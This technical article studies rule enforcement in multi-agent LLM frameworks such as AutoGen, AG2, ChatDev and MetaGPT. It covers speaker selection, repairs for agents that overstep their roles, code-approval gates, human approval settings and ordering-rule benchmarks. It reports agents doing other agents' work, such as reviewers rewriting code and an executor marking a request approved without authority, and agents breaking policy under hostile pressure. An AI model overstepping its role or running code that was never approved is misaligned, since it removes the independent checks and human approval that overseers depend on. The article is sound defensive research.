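The written rule is that "Only members of the same team can talk to one another", except that the two leaders may also talk to each other. An agent can suggest the next speaker by writing, for example, "NEXT: B1". It may suggest only one agent, which can't be itself or the previous speaker.

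As a transition graph, the team rule would be:

| After this agent | These agents may speak |
|---|---|
| A1 | A2, A3, B1 |
| A2 | A1, A3 |
| A3 | A1, A2 |
| B1 | B2, A1 |
| B2 | B1 |

The notebook chooses the next speaker with a Python function rather than a graph or a selecting model. If a "NEXT:" tag contains a valid name, the function gives that agent the turn. Otherwise, it applies the team rule, excludes the last two speakers and picks at random from the remaining agents.

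The printed run, with GPT-4, looks like a success. B2 gets the numbers and answers 45, and the agents appear to follow one another's suggestions. The code tells a different story. It treats everything after "NEXT: " as the agent's name, and in all four tagged messages the agent went on writing after the tag. So the function searched for an agent called "A1 Can you or any of your team members provide ...", found none and moved on to the random pick. This table reconstructs each selection from the code:

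| Speaker | Tag in the message | Agents left for the random pick | Next speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | None | B1 | B1 |
| B1 | A1 | A1 | A1 |
| A1 | A2, A3 | A2, A3 | A2 |
| A2 | None | A3 | A3 |
| A3 | None | A1 | A1 |
| A1 | B1 | A2, B1 | B1 |
| B1 | B2 | B2 | B2 |

Only one random pick could have contradicted a tag. After A1's second turn, the function could choose A2 or B1, and it happened to choose B1, the agent A1 had tagged. A1 had also tagged two agents in its first turn, although the rule allows only one. None of this had any visible effect.

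The bug may even have prevented violations of the team rule. When the function recognises a name after the tag, it gives that agent the turn without checking which team the agent is on. If A3 had ended a message with "NEXT: B2" and nothing after it, B2 would have spoken next, which would have broken the rule. The developer could fix both problems by making the function read only the first name after the tag and check it against the graph.

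The next table compares the mistakes that each version permits. In the prose and graph columns, a model selects the speaker.

| Mistake | Prose only | The notebook's code | Transition graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 speaks straight after A3 | Possible | Possible if A3's message ends in a clean tag | Impossible |
| A1 hands over to B1 before its team has supplied the numbers | Possible | Possible | Possible |
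| An agent tags two successors | Possible | Possible; the code picks at random | Possible; the model picks a legal agent |
| A2 addresses team B in its message | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The last row shows that none of the three mechanisms fully enforces the rule as worded. They control who speaks next, but every agent in a group chat receives every message. B2 therefore had both numbers as soon as A2 and A3 stated them, before either leader passed them on. If the teams had to keep information from each other, the developer would need separate conversations.

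In a later version from AG2, three teams of three agents count chocolates. The graph allows 24 of the 72 possible handovers. The role prompts tell each leader to find out its own team's total before suggesting another leader, but the graph doesn't include this condition, so leader A0 can hand over to B0 even if nobody in team A has reported a number. AG2's *FSM* includes a stricter layout, with one-way links from the first team's leader to the second's and from the second's to the third's. This fixes the order of the teams but doesn't make a leader finish counting before handing over.

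### What researchers have measured

Reliable data on how often models follow speaker rules are hard to find. The ideal study would give a current model a written speaking order and several permitted next speakers, then count how often it picked the right one, but the closest published results measure something else.

In a 2023 pilot, Wu and colleagues compared prompts for selecting speakers on twelve tasks. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate a precise rate, and the models are now several generations old, so the pilot is useful mainly as early evidence that the wording of the selection prompt matters.

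Two studies tested whether models can predict the next speaker in human conversation. In *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models predicted better when the current speaker chose who would speak next. When anyone could speak next, their accuracy was close to chance. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (2026) reports that people scored an F1 of only about 60% when choosing among four candidates in recorded meetings, and that text-based models did better.

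Participants in those conversations had no written speaking order to follow, so a wrong prediction didn't mean that anyone had broken a rule. The results suggest that an orchestrator's model will more easily identify the next speaker after an explicit handover than when anyone may speak. In a pipeline, a developer can have the engineer agent end its message by naming the reviewer, though this adds another prompted rule that the agent may fail to follow.

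Rehman and colleagues classify 36 of their 944 problem reports (3.8%) as role issues. Thirty of these concern errors in assigning roles, such as a CAMEL run that could not proceed because the compatibility scores for a role were too low. The other six concern wrong role labels in logs or chat histories, and the agents in those cases may have behaved correctly.

Speaker selection falls under orchestration and execution, a category that makes up 22.0% of the reports. The two most common types in that category are coordination and handover problems (62 reports) and execution-order errors (40). Rehman and colleagues list agent selection as a separate type, which is not among the top two and so can account for at most 40 reports, or 4.2% of the total. One example is a CrewAI manager model that did not pass queries on to other agents. Another report, filed under a different category, describes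 an AutoGen group chat that stopped working after an update from version 0.2.10 to 0.2.13. Software changes like this can break speaker selection even when the prompts stay the same.

The remaining guidance comes from developers' experience and from argument. Microsoft suggests that a model like GPT-4o can handle one selection condition per agent, while a smaller model such as Phi-4 needs the simplest possible prompt. Both models are old, so the exact limits have probably changed. When each agent needs several conditions, Microsoft recommends using a coded function or splitting the task into smaller ones. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) likewise argues that, beyond a certain point, more rules in an orchestrator's prompt compete for the model's attention.

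A developer can measure the error rate for a particular pipeline with fairly little effort by counting only selections where the rule applied and more than one agent was allowed to speak next. The log also has to separate the model's own choices from fallbacks. If about 300 independent selections contain no errors, the error rate is below 1% at 95% confidence.

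## Rules that keep an agent to its own role

A transition graph can guarantee that the reviewer speaks after the engineer, but it can't make the reviewer stick to reviewing. In the sales pipeline, the reviewer's role prompt includes the rule "Comment on the engineer's code. Do not rewrite it." Suppose the reviewer posts a complete new version of the script anyway. If the engineer copies it, no agent other than its author has reviewed the final code. The tests may still pass, so this can easily be a silent violation.

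In an example from Yang and colleagues, a ChatDev reviewer running on Qwen2.5-7B was told only to comment on a program meant to show users facts about different cultures. The reviewer correctly pointed out that the main feature was missing, but then wrote the feature itself and added the rewritten program to its suggestions.

ChatDev's software does little to prevent this. One published version stores the review's outcome as comments, puts them in the programmer's next prompt, and then updates the project's files with whatever code the programmer sends back. The reviewer's version of the code can't reach the files directly, but the programmer can copy it.

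### Where one role ends and another begins

Yang and colleagues treat a piece of work as belonging to the agent whose role prompt assigns it. This makes role overstepping narrower than MAST's category of role disobedience.

When the judge goes by the role prompts, an agent often has to guess part of the boundary it will be held to, because it doesn't receive the other agents' prompts. An instruction such as "Do not rewrite the code" is clear by itself, but "You are responsible for the product" is clear only if the agent also knows what the other agents are responsible for.

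ChatDev's prompts for its two most senior agents show how much roles can overlap. As reprinted in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025), the chief executive's prompt describes an "active decision-maker on users' demands" who is also a "leader, manager, and executor". The chief product officer's prompt covers "all product-related matters", including design and strategy. A user's demand for software is a product-related matter, so either agent could follow its own prompt and still do work assigned to the other.

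These two agents also overstep the most. In Yang and colleagues' set of 2,000 tasks, ChatDev's chief executive overstepped in 35.7% of tasks, its product officer in 31.9% and its code reviewer in 18.5%, while none of its other three roles exceeded 1.4%. In MetaGPT, the product manager overstepped in 19.2% of tasks, the project manager in 15.7% and no other role in more than 2.1%. The programmer and the engineer hardly ever overstep. One plausible reason is that an agent asked for code can satisfy the request by writing code, whereas an agent asked to discuss or assess something can always go on to do the next step itself. Since few roles overstep often, a developer who wants to reduce overstepping may need to deal with only two or three agents.

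### Training agents to stay in role

Zhou and colleagues studied the discussion between ChatDev's chief executive and product officer agents at the start of a project. They ran 500 test cases from SWE-Dev, a collection of software development tasks, and counted the cases in which an agent left its role at least once in ten turns. With prompts alone, this happened in 46.4% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 43.4% for Llama-3.1-8B.

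To reduce these rates, they had Qwen run many such discussions and kept only those in which both agents stayed in role and used the required format. They then trained each agent's model to imitate these discussions using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. LoRA trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

The training also rewarded a better role clarity score. Suppose, for illustration, that the similarities between transcripts and role descriptions are:

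| | Chief executive's role | Product officer's role |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's transcript | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Product officer's transcript | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The weights that the softmax produces from these rows depend on a setting called the temperature, *τ*, which controls how strongly it exaggerates differences. With *τ* = 1, each agent puts a weight of 0.55 on its own role and 0.45 on the other's. The role clarity matrix is what remains after subtracting the ideal weights of 1 and 0:

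*M* = [−0.45, 0.45; 0.45, −0.45]

The square root of the sum of its squared entries is 0.9, so the score is 1 / (1 + 0.9), or 0.53. With *τ* = 0.1, the same transcripts give weights of 0.88 and 0.12 and a score of 0.81.

So the score can change greatly even if the transcripts stay the same. With *τ* = 1, two agents could never score above 0.81, even if each transcript were as similar as possible to its own role and as dissimilar as possible to the other. The trained Qwen agents scored 0.91, so Zhou and colleagues must have used a lower temperature. At a lower temperature, the untrained agents' score of 0.53 means their transcripts hardly resembled one role more than the other.

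During training, the model minimises

*L* = *L*(text) + *λ* *L*(role),

where *L*(text) is the usual penalty for predicting the example discussions badly and *λ* sets the importance of the second term. *L*(role) is the average of −log *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the softmax weight that agent *i*'s transcript gives to its own role. The penalty is zero when the weight is 1 and grows as the weight falls.

The table shows the share of cases with overstepping after different versions of the training.

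| Agents trained | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.4% | 43.4% |
| Chief executive only | 40.6% | 0.65% |
| Product officer only | 18.0% | 15.6% |
| Both | 8.4% | 0.2% |
| Both, without the clarity term | 10.6% | 0.0% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the examples. With Qwen, the clarity term prevented overstepping in only 11 more cases out of 500, a difference that chance could easily produce. With Llama, overstepping was slightly less common without the term. Which agent it matters most to train depends on the model. Training the chief executive alone nearly solved the problem with Llama but barely helped with Qwen.

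It is less clear what the trained agents stopped doing, because the violation rates depend on the marker that ends a discussion. Zhou and colleagues treat a properly formatted marker as a sign that the agents kept to their roles. Accepting badly formatted markers too should therefore lower the violation rate, but it gave Qwen a much higher one, which is hard to reconcile with their description. They also used the marker to select the training examples. The fall in the rate therefore shows that the models learned to end discussions in the required form, but it is weaker evidence that they stopped doing each other's jobs.

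Training greatly reduced overstepping but improved the finished software only modestly. On SRDD, ChatDev's collection of 1,200 software requests, the overstepping rate fell from 81.3% to 15.5% with Qwen and from 62.3% to zero with Llama. The score that the abstract calls the task success rate rose from 0.677 to 0.691 with Qwen and from 0.617 to 0.676 with Llama. It is an average of three measures: the share of code without unfinished placeholders, the share of programs that run, and the similarity between the code and the request. With Qwen, the share of programs that run fell from 97.1% to 95.6%.

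The design of ChatDev may explain part of this. Its opening discussion mainly has to settle what kind of product to build, such as an application or a website. If the agents never mark a conclusion, the software can start a short extra exchange to get one. An agent can therefore overstep its role badly there without much effect on the program.

### Four repairs compared

Yang and colleagues offer developers the most useful comparison because they tested four repairs on the same 1,200 SRDD tasks and reported the costs. They applied each repair only to the roles that often overstep. Their GPT-4o judge labelled the results, so the results don't depend on ChatDev's marker.

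The simplest fix adds a reminder and two examples from other tasks to the role prompt, one of an agent staying in role and one of an agent overstepping. In the judge-and-regenerate fix, GPT-4o reads every message from the selected roles. If a message oversteps the agent's role, the agent gets it back with a short explanation and writes another. Fine-tuning uses LoRA again, with 800 examples of good behaviour per role but without the clarity term. Activation steering changes the model's internal state as it generates text.

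These are the results for ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B:

| Repair | Tasks with an overstep | Separate oversteps | Quality | Seconds per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts alone | 42.67% | 987 | 0.755 | 341 | 37,700 |
| Two examples | 25.92% | 389 | 0.813 | 294 | 31,900 |
| Judge and regenerate | 15.25% | 257 | 0.811 | 461 | 51,300 |
| Fine-tuning | 11.50% | 196 | 0.830 | 228 | 26,100 |
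| Activation steering | 7.75% | 132 | 0.838 | 211 | 24,300 |

The two examples seem well worth including. They prevented about 60% of the separate oversteps, required no access to the model's weights, and made the pipeline faster, presumably because the agents wrote less unnecessary text. Judge-and-regenerate prevented more oversteps, but it was the only repair that made tasks slower and more expensive than prompts alone.

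The ranking varies across systems. In MetaGPT with Llama-3.1-8B, agents given prompts alone overstepped in 25.33% of tasks. Steering was again best, at 7.83%, but judge-and-regenerate (15.33%) did better than fine-tuning (19.33%), which was slightly worse than adding two examples (18.75%).

GPT-4o scores the results in this comparison and also acts as the judge in judge-and-regenerate, with almost the same prompt. This should make that repair look more effective than it is, since it removes the kind of message that the scoring judge would count as an overstep. Oversteps still remained in 15% of tasks. The agent gets only one new attempt, and a small model may repeat its mistake even after an explanation. A developer who uses a different judge in production could see worse results.

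This repair is based on a more elaborate version in *Detecting and Repairing Role Drift in Multi-Agent Collaboration with Lightweight Protocols* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026). In that version, every message must begin with the agent's role, what it will deliver in this turn and what it needs from others. Simple code checks these headers first, and an LLM judge handles the unclear cases. An agent that drifts is asked to reflect and try again. If it keeps drifting on the same piece of work, the orchestrator goes back to the last good state and gives the work to the agent whose role fits it. This last step seems sensible, because repeated overstepping can be a sign that the developer gave the work to the wrong agent.

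Wang and colleagues tested teams of four GPT-4 agents on 150 software and research tasks. With ordinary prompts, an average of 18.7 turns per task involved drift; the headers alone reduced this to 12.4 and the full system to 6.1. Task success rose from 52.3% to 76.1%. Their broad definition of drift includes duplicated work, contradictory decisions and unproductive debates, so the counts aren't comparable with those in the table above. Tasks also took 19 minutes instead of 28 because the agents redid much less work. The simpler version that Yang and colleagues tested added the work of judging without saving as much work in return.

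### How activation steering works

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and each layer of the model changes them before the model picks the next token. Steering adds something to these numbers at one layer. Yang and colleagues prepare it separately for each role:

1. They give the model the same piece of work with and without the role prompt and subtract one set of activations from the other. The average difference over many pieces of work is the steering vector *v*. It represents what the role prompt normally does to the model's internal state.
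2. They collect examples of the role being kept and overstepped, and train a simple detector on the activations. For activations *h*, the detector estimates the probability of overstepping as *p* = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*), where *w* and *b* are learned and *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
3. While the agent writes, they replace *h* at every token with

*h*′ = *h* + *α* *p* *v*,

where *α* is a fixed strength, 1.2 for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama.

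This strengthens the role prompt's effect when the agent seems about to ignore it. If the detector estimates a 50% probability that Qwen will overstep its role, the software adds 0.6 times the role prompt's average effect. If the probability is close to zero, it adds almost nothing. For the code reviewer, the estimated probability began to rise before any rewritten code appeared. With steering, the reviewer ended by telling the programmer what to add.

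Varying the steering strength matters. Constant steering at full strength reduced the overstepping rate further, to 5.92%, but quality fell from 0.838 to 0.821 and the agents occasionally wrote nonsense. Switching the steering fully on or off with 50% probability left the rate at 9.83%.

Preparing the vector and detector for one role took about an eighth as much computation as fine-tuning, and 16 GB of memory instead of 45 GB. However, developers can steer a model only if they can read and change its activations. They can't do this with models available only through a company's API, which excludes most pipelines built on the strongest models.

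### Revising messages before other agents see them

In *ATC* (Agent Trajectory Control), Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026) propose a repair that also works for such closed models. To correct overstepping, which they call role drift, their system checks and rewrites each message before it joins the shared conversation.

Maliha and colleagues ran their main test on EntCollabBench, a simulated company that Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*. The benchmark has 300 tasks, such as updating a staff record or reviewing a purchase, and comes with 11 agents in six departments. Instead of those agents, they used teams with ten or twelve general roles, such as planner, retriever, verifier and executor.

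The table gives the share of turns that an automated judge rated as consistent with the agent's role. In the fixed workflow, software sets the order in which agents communicate.

| Team | Prompts alone | Fixed workflow | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, one model | 72.6% | 82.6% | 91.8% |
| Ten agents, five model families | 69.7% | 80.4% | 92.7% |
| Twelve agents, at least five families | 67.4% | 78.2% | 93.5% |

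If turns were independent, a 12-message run would stay entirely in role less than 1% of the time with prompts alone in the largest team, and about 45% of the time with ATC.

To decide how far a message strays, ATC converts it into a vector that is meant to represent what the message does. It then adds up four signals:

*E* = *D*(outside) + *D*(leakage) + 0.5 *D*(speech) + 0.75 *D*(contract)

- *D*(outside) measures how much of the vector lies outside the agent's own role. ATC represents a role as a set of directions, which it derives from the role description and examples of good behaviour.
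- *D*(leakage) measures how much of the vector lies in the directions that belong to all the other roles.
- *D*(speech) adds up a classifier's confidence that the message contains kinds of statement the role may not make. A retriever, for instance, may report evidence but not delegate work.
- *D*(contract) counts forbidden behaviours that are present, such as changing shared records without authority, and required behaviours that are missing.

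If the only two directions are planning and verifying, a verifier's message with the vector (0.8, 0.6) is mostly planning. The part outside the verifier's role has length 0.8, and the first two signals both equal the square of that length, 0.64. With more roles, which can overlap, the two signals differ because a message can be outside the agent's role without being in another agent's. In a pilot sample, the two signals were strongly correlated (0.76), so agents that left their own role tended to move into another one. The average total was 0.36 for turns in role and 1.47 for turns out of role.

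ATC next calculates a target vector inside the agent's role. The target *z*′ is the one that minimises

‖*z*′ − *z*‖² + *λ*‖*Qz*′‖²,

where *z* is the original message's vector and *Qz*′ is the part of the target that lies in other roles. The first term keeps the new message close to the old one, and the second keeps it away from other agents' work. With a closed model, ATC then requests a revision of the message that fits the role.

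In one example, an executor said it would mark a request as approved in the shared memory. In the revised message, it said it could respond only after the verifier had confirmed the approval and the memory writer had recorded it. In another example, a memory writer recommended option B because it was cheaper. The revised message only recorded that option B had the lowest cost.

ATC can still let violations through, although the paper's title includes the word "enforcement". It scores a message again after revision, but the published algorithm releases the message whatever the score. ATC also works on what agents write, so the developer still has to control what the agents' tool calls can do.

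Some signals contribute more than others. In the twelve-agent team, removing *D*(outside) reduced the share of turns in role from 93.5% to 80.1%, and removing the leakage penalty reduced it to 84.3%. Without the speech or contract signals, the share was still about 87%. Revising only the quarter of messages with the highest scores gave 85.1%, well above the share with prompts alone. A larger *λ* can make revisions more harmful when roles legitimately share activities such as weighing evidence. In 100 turns with this kind of overlap, the revisions did harm in about 6% of cases with *λ* = 0.5 and in 18% with *λ* = 2.

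### Larger and mixed teams

With prompts alone, the share of turns in role fell by about three points when the ten agents used five model families instead of one, and by another two when the team grew to twelve. Maliha and colleagues saw the same decline on two other benchmarks, one for general collaboration and one for fixing bugs in real software. Mixing models may cause more confusion because they differ in how they follow instructions and express uncertainty. The changes are small, though, and expanding the team from ten to twelve agents also added two roles, a policy auditor and a domain specialist, whose work could easily overlap with the verifier's.

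ATC's advantage over prompts alone grew from 19 to 26 points across the three teams. When the experimenters asked an agent to do another agent's job, the twelve-agent team completed 42.5% of tasks with prompts alone and 70.8% with ATC. This test is realistic because any agent in a group chat can ask another for something outside its role.

Several details make the exact figures hard to trust. The paper doesn't name the models or report any comparison between the judge's labels and human ones. One of its other measures is the average of *E* itself, which ATC is designed to reduce, so improvement on that measure means very little. The call counts are also puzzling. The twelve-agent team made 12.4 model calls per task with prompts alone and only 15.2 with ATC, which supposedly rewrote every message. Rewriting every message should roughly double the calls, unless the count leaves out some revisions.

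At 12.4 calls per task, each of the twelve agents spoke about once on average. Maliha and colleagues present drift as a problem that builds up over long conversations, so runs this short provide little evidence about it.

### Whether larger models overstep too

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are small models from 2024, so the problem may have disappeared since. Yang and colleagues found less overstepping in larger models, but the decline was gentle. In ChatDev, the rate fell from 55.9% for the smallest Qwen2.5 version they tested to 35.8% for the version with 14 billion parameters, which is still far smaller than a leading model.

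The evidence on larger models concerns a slightly different failure. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had two agents negotiate, for example as a hotel and a customer booking a room. Sometimes the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and propose packages to the hotel's agent. This role reversal occurred in 5% to 70% of completed conversations, depending on the model and setting. Models with step-by-step reasoning averaged 32.8%, and more reasoning effort made no difference. GPT-5 had the lowest average rate of these, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had consistently high rates.

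Llama-3.1-8B overstepped its role in 43.4% of Zhou and colleagues' cases but reversed roles in only 11.5% of these negotiations, well below the average for much more capable models. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will leave its role, and a model's rate in one pipeline may be of little use for predicting its rate in another. An important difference between the two settings is that a buyer and a seller have conflicting goals, unlike a reviewer and an engineer.

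In *TeamBench* by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), verifiers whose role was set only by a prompt tried 256 times to edit another agent's code. The study used compact models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

### Whether overstepping makes the results worse

In Yang and colleagues' ChatDev runs, tasks with an overstep had 21% lower quality scores and took 86% longer than tasks without one. Task difficulty could explain both differences even if overstepping did no harm. A difficult request can lead to worse software and also to longer conversations, which give agents more chances to overstep.

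The results of the two repairs allow a rough test of whether they helped only by reducing overstepping. If the comparison covers the same 1,200 tasks, the averages imply that tasks without an overstep scored about 0.83 and took about 250 seconds. Even if overstepping caused the whole difference between tasks with and without it, eliminating it would only bring the overall averages to those values. Steering did better, reaching 0.838 and 211 seconds, although 7.75% of tasks still had an overstep. Fine-tuning also averaged less than 250 seconds. Both repairs must therefore have helped in some other way too, perhaps by making the agents' messages shorter and more focused.

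The evidence for ATC has a similar problem. With ATC, the twelve-agent team's success rate on EntCollabBench's workflow tasks rose from 59.2% to 76.4%. But ATC adds both role checks and a second draft of every message, and Maliha and colleagues did not compare it with a system that added only the second draft. Some of the gain could therefore come from the extra editing.

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that keeping agents in role improves quality only slightly, at least in ChatDev's opening discussion. With Qwen, a 66-point fall in overstepping came with a quality gain of 0.014. Staying in role is also not enough to complete the work. In the original EntCollabBench, each agent can use only the tools its role permits, and the server rejects calls without valid credentials. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model Yu and colleagues tested, still completed only 62% of tasks. Agents often failed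 to hand work over, or did so without the document or details the next agent needed.

The harm can also be something the quality score doesn't measure. About 93% of the negotiations that Shekkizhar and colleagues ran ended in a deal, but a customer's agent that has started to argue for the hotel may accept a worse price. In the sales pipeline, even if the reviewer's rewritten script were better than the engineer's and the monthly totals were right, the developer would have lost the independent check that the reviewer was there to provide. To test whether this matters in practice, a developer could plant bugs in the engineer's scripts and compare how many remain when the reviewer only comments with how many remain when it rewrites.

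## Rules about when code may run

A review protects the sales pipeline only if it happens before the script runs. The approval rule, "Run only code that the reviewer has approved", is meant to ensure this order. It applies to the code executor, which usually has no language model, so we first need to check whether any model reads the rule.

### What makes the executor run code

An executor acts when the orchestrator gives it a turn. In AG2, an agent then goes through a fixed list of ways to reply and stops at the first that produces an answer. According to the source code in AG2's *UserProxyAgent*, the order is roughly:

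1. Check whether the conversation should end and whether a person wants to reply.
2. Carry out any tool calls in the latest message.
3. Look for code and run it.
4. Call the language model, if the agent has one.

To find code, the executor searches backwards from the newest message until it reaches its own last message. It stops at the first message that contains a code block, runs its blocks in order until one fails, and posts the exit code and output. AG2 uses this routine unless the developer supplies a separate executor object. The developer can also limit the search to a fixed number of messages.

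This routine doesn't check who wrote the code or whether anyone approved it. Suppose the reviewer writes "The December total is wrong, do not run this" and the orchestrator picks the executor next. The reviewer's message contains no code block, so the executor skips it and runs the engineer's script. If the reviewer quotes two lines of the script in a code block to point out the mistake, the executor runs those two lines instead of the script.

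Microsoft's AutoGen executor differs slightly in that it collects the code blocks from all the messages it receives, as *Source code for autogen_agentchat.agents._code_executor_agent* shows. If these include a rejected draft and its replacement, it tries to run both. The developer can give it a list of agents whose code it may run. Listing only the engineer would stop it from running code quoted by the reviewer, but the executor would still run any script the engineer posts, reviewed or not.

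### System messages that no model reads

A developer can give either executor a system message such as "Run only approved code", but an executor without a model never uses it. AG2's UserProxyAgent, a class that stands in for the user and can run code, has no model by default, so the software skips step 4. Microsoft documents that its executor uses the system message only if the developer supplies a model. Both frameworks accept the unused message without a warning.

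The sentence could still have an effect if the orchestrator's model receives it as a description of the executor. Whether this happens depends on the class of agent:

| Executor without a model | What the speaker selector receives if the developer writes no description |
|---|---|
| AG2's general class, ConversableAgent | The system message |
| AG2's UserProxyAgent | A fixed text |
| Microsoft's CodeExecutorAgent | A fixed text |

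Only some AG2 agent classes use the system message as the default description. The code for the general class does this. The manual entry for UserProxyAgent also lists the system message as the default, but the code below the entry uses a standard text instead. For an executor that never asks for human input, this text describes a computer terminal that only runs scripts, and it doesn't mention approval.

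A developer who wants the selector to apply the rule should therefore state it explicitly in the description. Wording it as a condition for choosing the executor also helps, such as "Choose the executor only after the reviewer has approved the engineer's latest code." The approval rule then becomes a rule about who speaks next, and it can fail in the same ways as other such rules.

Giving the executor its own model doesn't solve the problem. In AG2, the executor runs the engineer's script before its model could receive the rule. In Microsoft's version, adding a model makes the executor write code as well as run it. The software runs the code as soon as the model writes it, and the model then comments on the result, all within one turn. The model receives the system message, but the reviewer gets no turn before the code runs.

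### Where human approval comes in

AG2's setting for human input has three values, and only one of them lets a person check code each time before it runs:

- With ALWAYS, the software asks for a person's input at step 1 of every turn. Pressing Enter lets the agent continue, so any code it finds will run. Typing a reply sends that reply instead, and the code doesn't run in that turn. Typing "exit" ends the conversation.
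- With TERMINATE, the software asks only when a message meets the termination condition or the agent reaches its limit on automatic replies, which is 100 by default. Until then, code runs without approval.
- With NEVER, it doesn't ask at all.

UserProxyAgent defaults to ALWAYS, while the general class defaults to TERMINATE. A developer who switches from UserProxyAgent to the general class could lose the approval step without noticing.

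Even with ALWAYS, a user can easily approve code by accident. The on-screen question gives Enter as the key to "skip and use auto-reply", with no warning that this may run a script.

A script that a person has rejected may also run later. The default search goes back only to the executor's last message, and the person's reply counts as one, so later searches don't reach the rejected script. A search over a fixed number of messages doesn't stop at that reply. In AG2's research team, the executor searches the last three messages. If a person rejects a script and the engineer asks "What is wrong with it?" without posting new code, those three messages are the script, the refusal and the question, so pressing Enter would run the rejected script.

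Newer tools require approval of a specific action. The function described in AG2's *Approval Required* makes a person approve or deny a tool call before it runs. If the developer hasn't set up a way to reach a person, the tool doesn't run and the turn ends. According to AG2, the model doesn't get an error message that it could try to work around. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, the application receives the name and arguments of the function that needs approval, and returns a yes or no.

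This design is better for approving code because, if the script is one of the arguments, the person can see exactly what will run. However, AG2's approval function applies to tool calls, not to code blocks that an executor finds in the conversation, so the developer would first have to make code execution a tool.

### Unreviewed code in the sales pipeline

Suppose the engineer has posted the script that totals the shop's sales, and the reviewer hasn't seen it yet. The developer has put the approval rule in the executor's description.

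The orchestrator's model now receives the conversation and the descriptions, and should pick the reviewer. If it picks the executor, or if the software falls back on the executor after a failed selection, the script runs unreviewed, and this violation can easily go unnoticed.

A coded gate would work differently:

1. Only the reviewer has an "approve" tool. When the reviewer calls it, the software stores a fingerprint of the script under review, meaning a short code that changes if the text changes.
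2. Before running anything, the executor calculates the fingerprint of the code it has found.
3. If that fingerprint isn't among the approved ones, the executor runs nothing and posts a message that the script still needs review.

The gate needs to check which script the reviewer approved. A simpler gate that only checks whether the reviewer has approved something would miss several cases:

| Event | Rule in the description | Gate checks for any approval | Gate checks for this exact script |
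|---|---|---|---|
| The executor gets a turn before any review | The script runs | Blocked | Blocked |
| The engineer changes the script after approval, and the executor goes next | The new version runs | The new version runs | Blocked |
| After approving, the reviewer quotes two lines in a code block | The two lines run | The two lines run | Blocked |
| The reviewer approves a faulty script | The script runs | The script runs | The script runs |

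The last row still depends on the reviewer's model. *LLM-as-Code* recommends this kind of division, in which code controls the order of steps and the model decides things such as whether a check has passed. The gate also doesn't limit what an approved script can do. Sandboxing is meant to do that, and AG2's *Code Execution* advises against running code directly on the host machine in production.

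### "Only after" as a formal rule

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, define a small language for rules about the order of an agent's actions. In simplified notation, the approval rule would be:

for every time *t*, if run(*c*) happens at *t*, then approve(*c*) happened at some earlier time *t*′ < *t*.

The same *c* has to appear on both sides of the rule, or approving one script would permit another to run. One of the paper's examples has the same structure. A customer-service agent must identify the customer before opening an order, and the formal rule also requires that this customer owns the order. Otherwise, customers could identify themselves correctly and then see someone else's order.

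"Only after" rules suit a gate because the software can detect a violation before carrying out the action. But a rule such as "every approved script must eventually run" can't be broken until the conversation ends, since the script could always run later. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) therefore checks such rules only after the run.

### How often models follow ordering rules

The best available measurements come from agents that must perform checks before acting, usually in customer service. They don't test an orchestrator that must hold back a code executor, but the required behaviour is similar.

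*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark later renamed SOPBench, gives the agent rules in its prompt and implements the same rules in a program, which enforces them and provides the correct result for comparison. The 663 tasks cover banking, a vehicle licensing office, a library, healthcare and an online market. Some rules require one check, some require several or offer alternatives, and others set an order. For example, before renewing vehicle insurance, the agent must verify first that the user has a registered vehicle and then that the vehicle has insurance.

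The conditions that were true varied between tests, so the agent sometimes had to refuse the request. To pass, an agent had to break no constraint, leave the database in the correct state and make all the required checks before acting. An agent that skipped a check but guessed the right answer still failed.

GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49% and Llama 3.1 70B 31%. The more expensive reasoning models attempted only the healthcare tasks, where o1 passed 92% and GPT-4o 74%. An agent could fail by refusing a permitted request as well as by breaking a rule, so GPT-4o's 31% failure rate is an upper limit on how often it broke the rules in these tasks. All of these models are now very old.

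Kamath and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which another LLM plays the customer. They used 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline, and wrote 17 hostile tasks for each, in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids, such as details of another person's order. The table shows the share of tasks in which agents followed the whole policy with no enforcement. The policies include ordering rules and other rules, such as which payment method may receive a refund.

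| Model | Shop | Airline | Shop, hostile | Airline, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 35.3% | 70.6% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.3% | 70.6% | 78.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 23.5% | 47.1% |

With enforcement, every figure in the table became 100%.

On the ordinary tasks, the table implies that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both complied about 86% of the time. The gap between their overall rates in the abstract, 77.4% for Claude and 83.7% for GPT-5, therefore comes mainly from the hostile tasks. Those results are much less precise because each model had only 17 such tasks. Qwen complied more often on hostile tasks, probably because its conversations were much shorter and gave it fewer opportunities to break a rule, not because it resists pressure well.

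### How enforcement affects the work

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, which checks each proposed tool call against the rules and the earlier calls. It uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. If a call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model try again. It can go back and change part of an open model's call, such as one argument, but it has to ask a closed model for a new call. If the retries run out, Agent-C returns an error instead of making the call.

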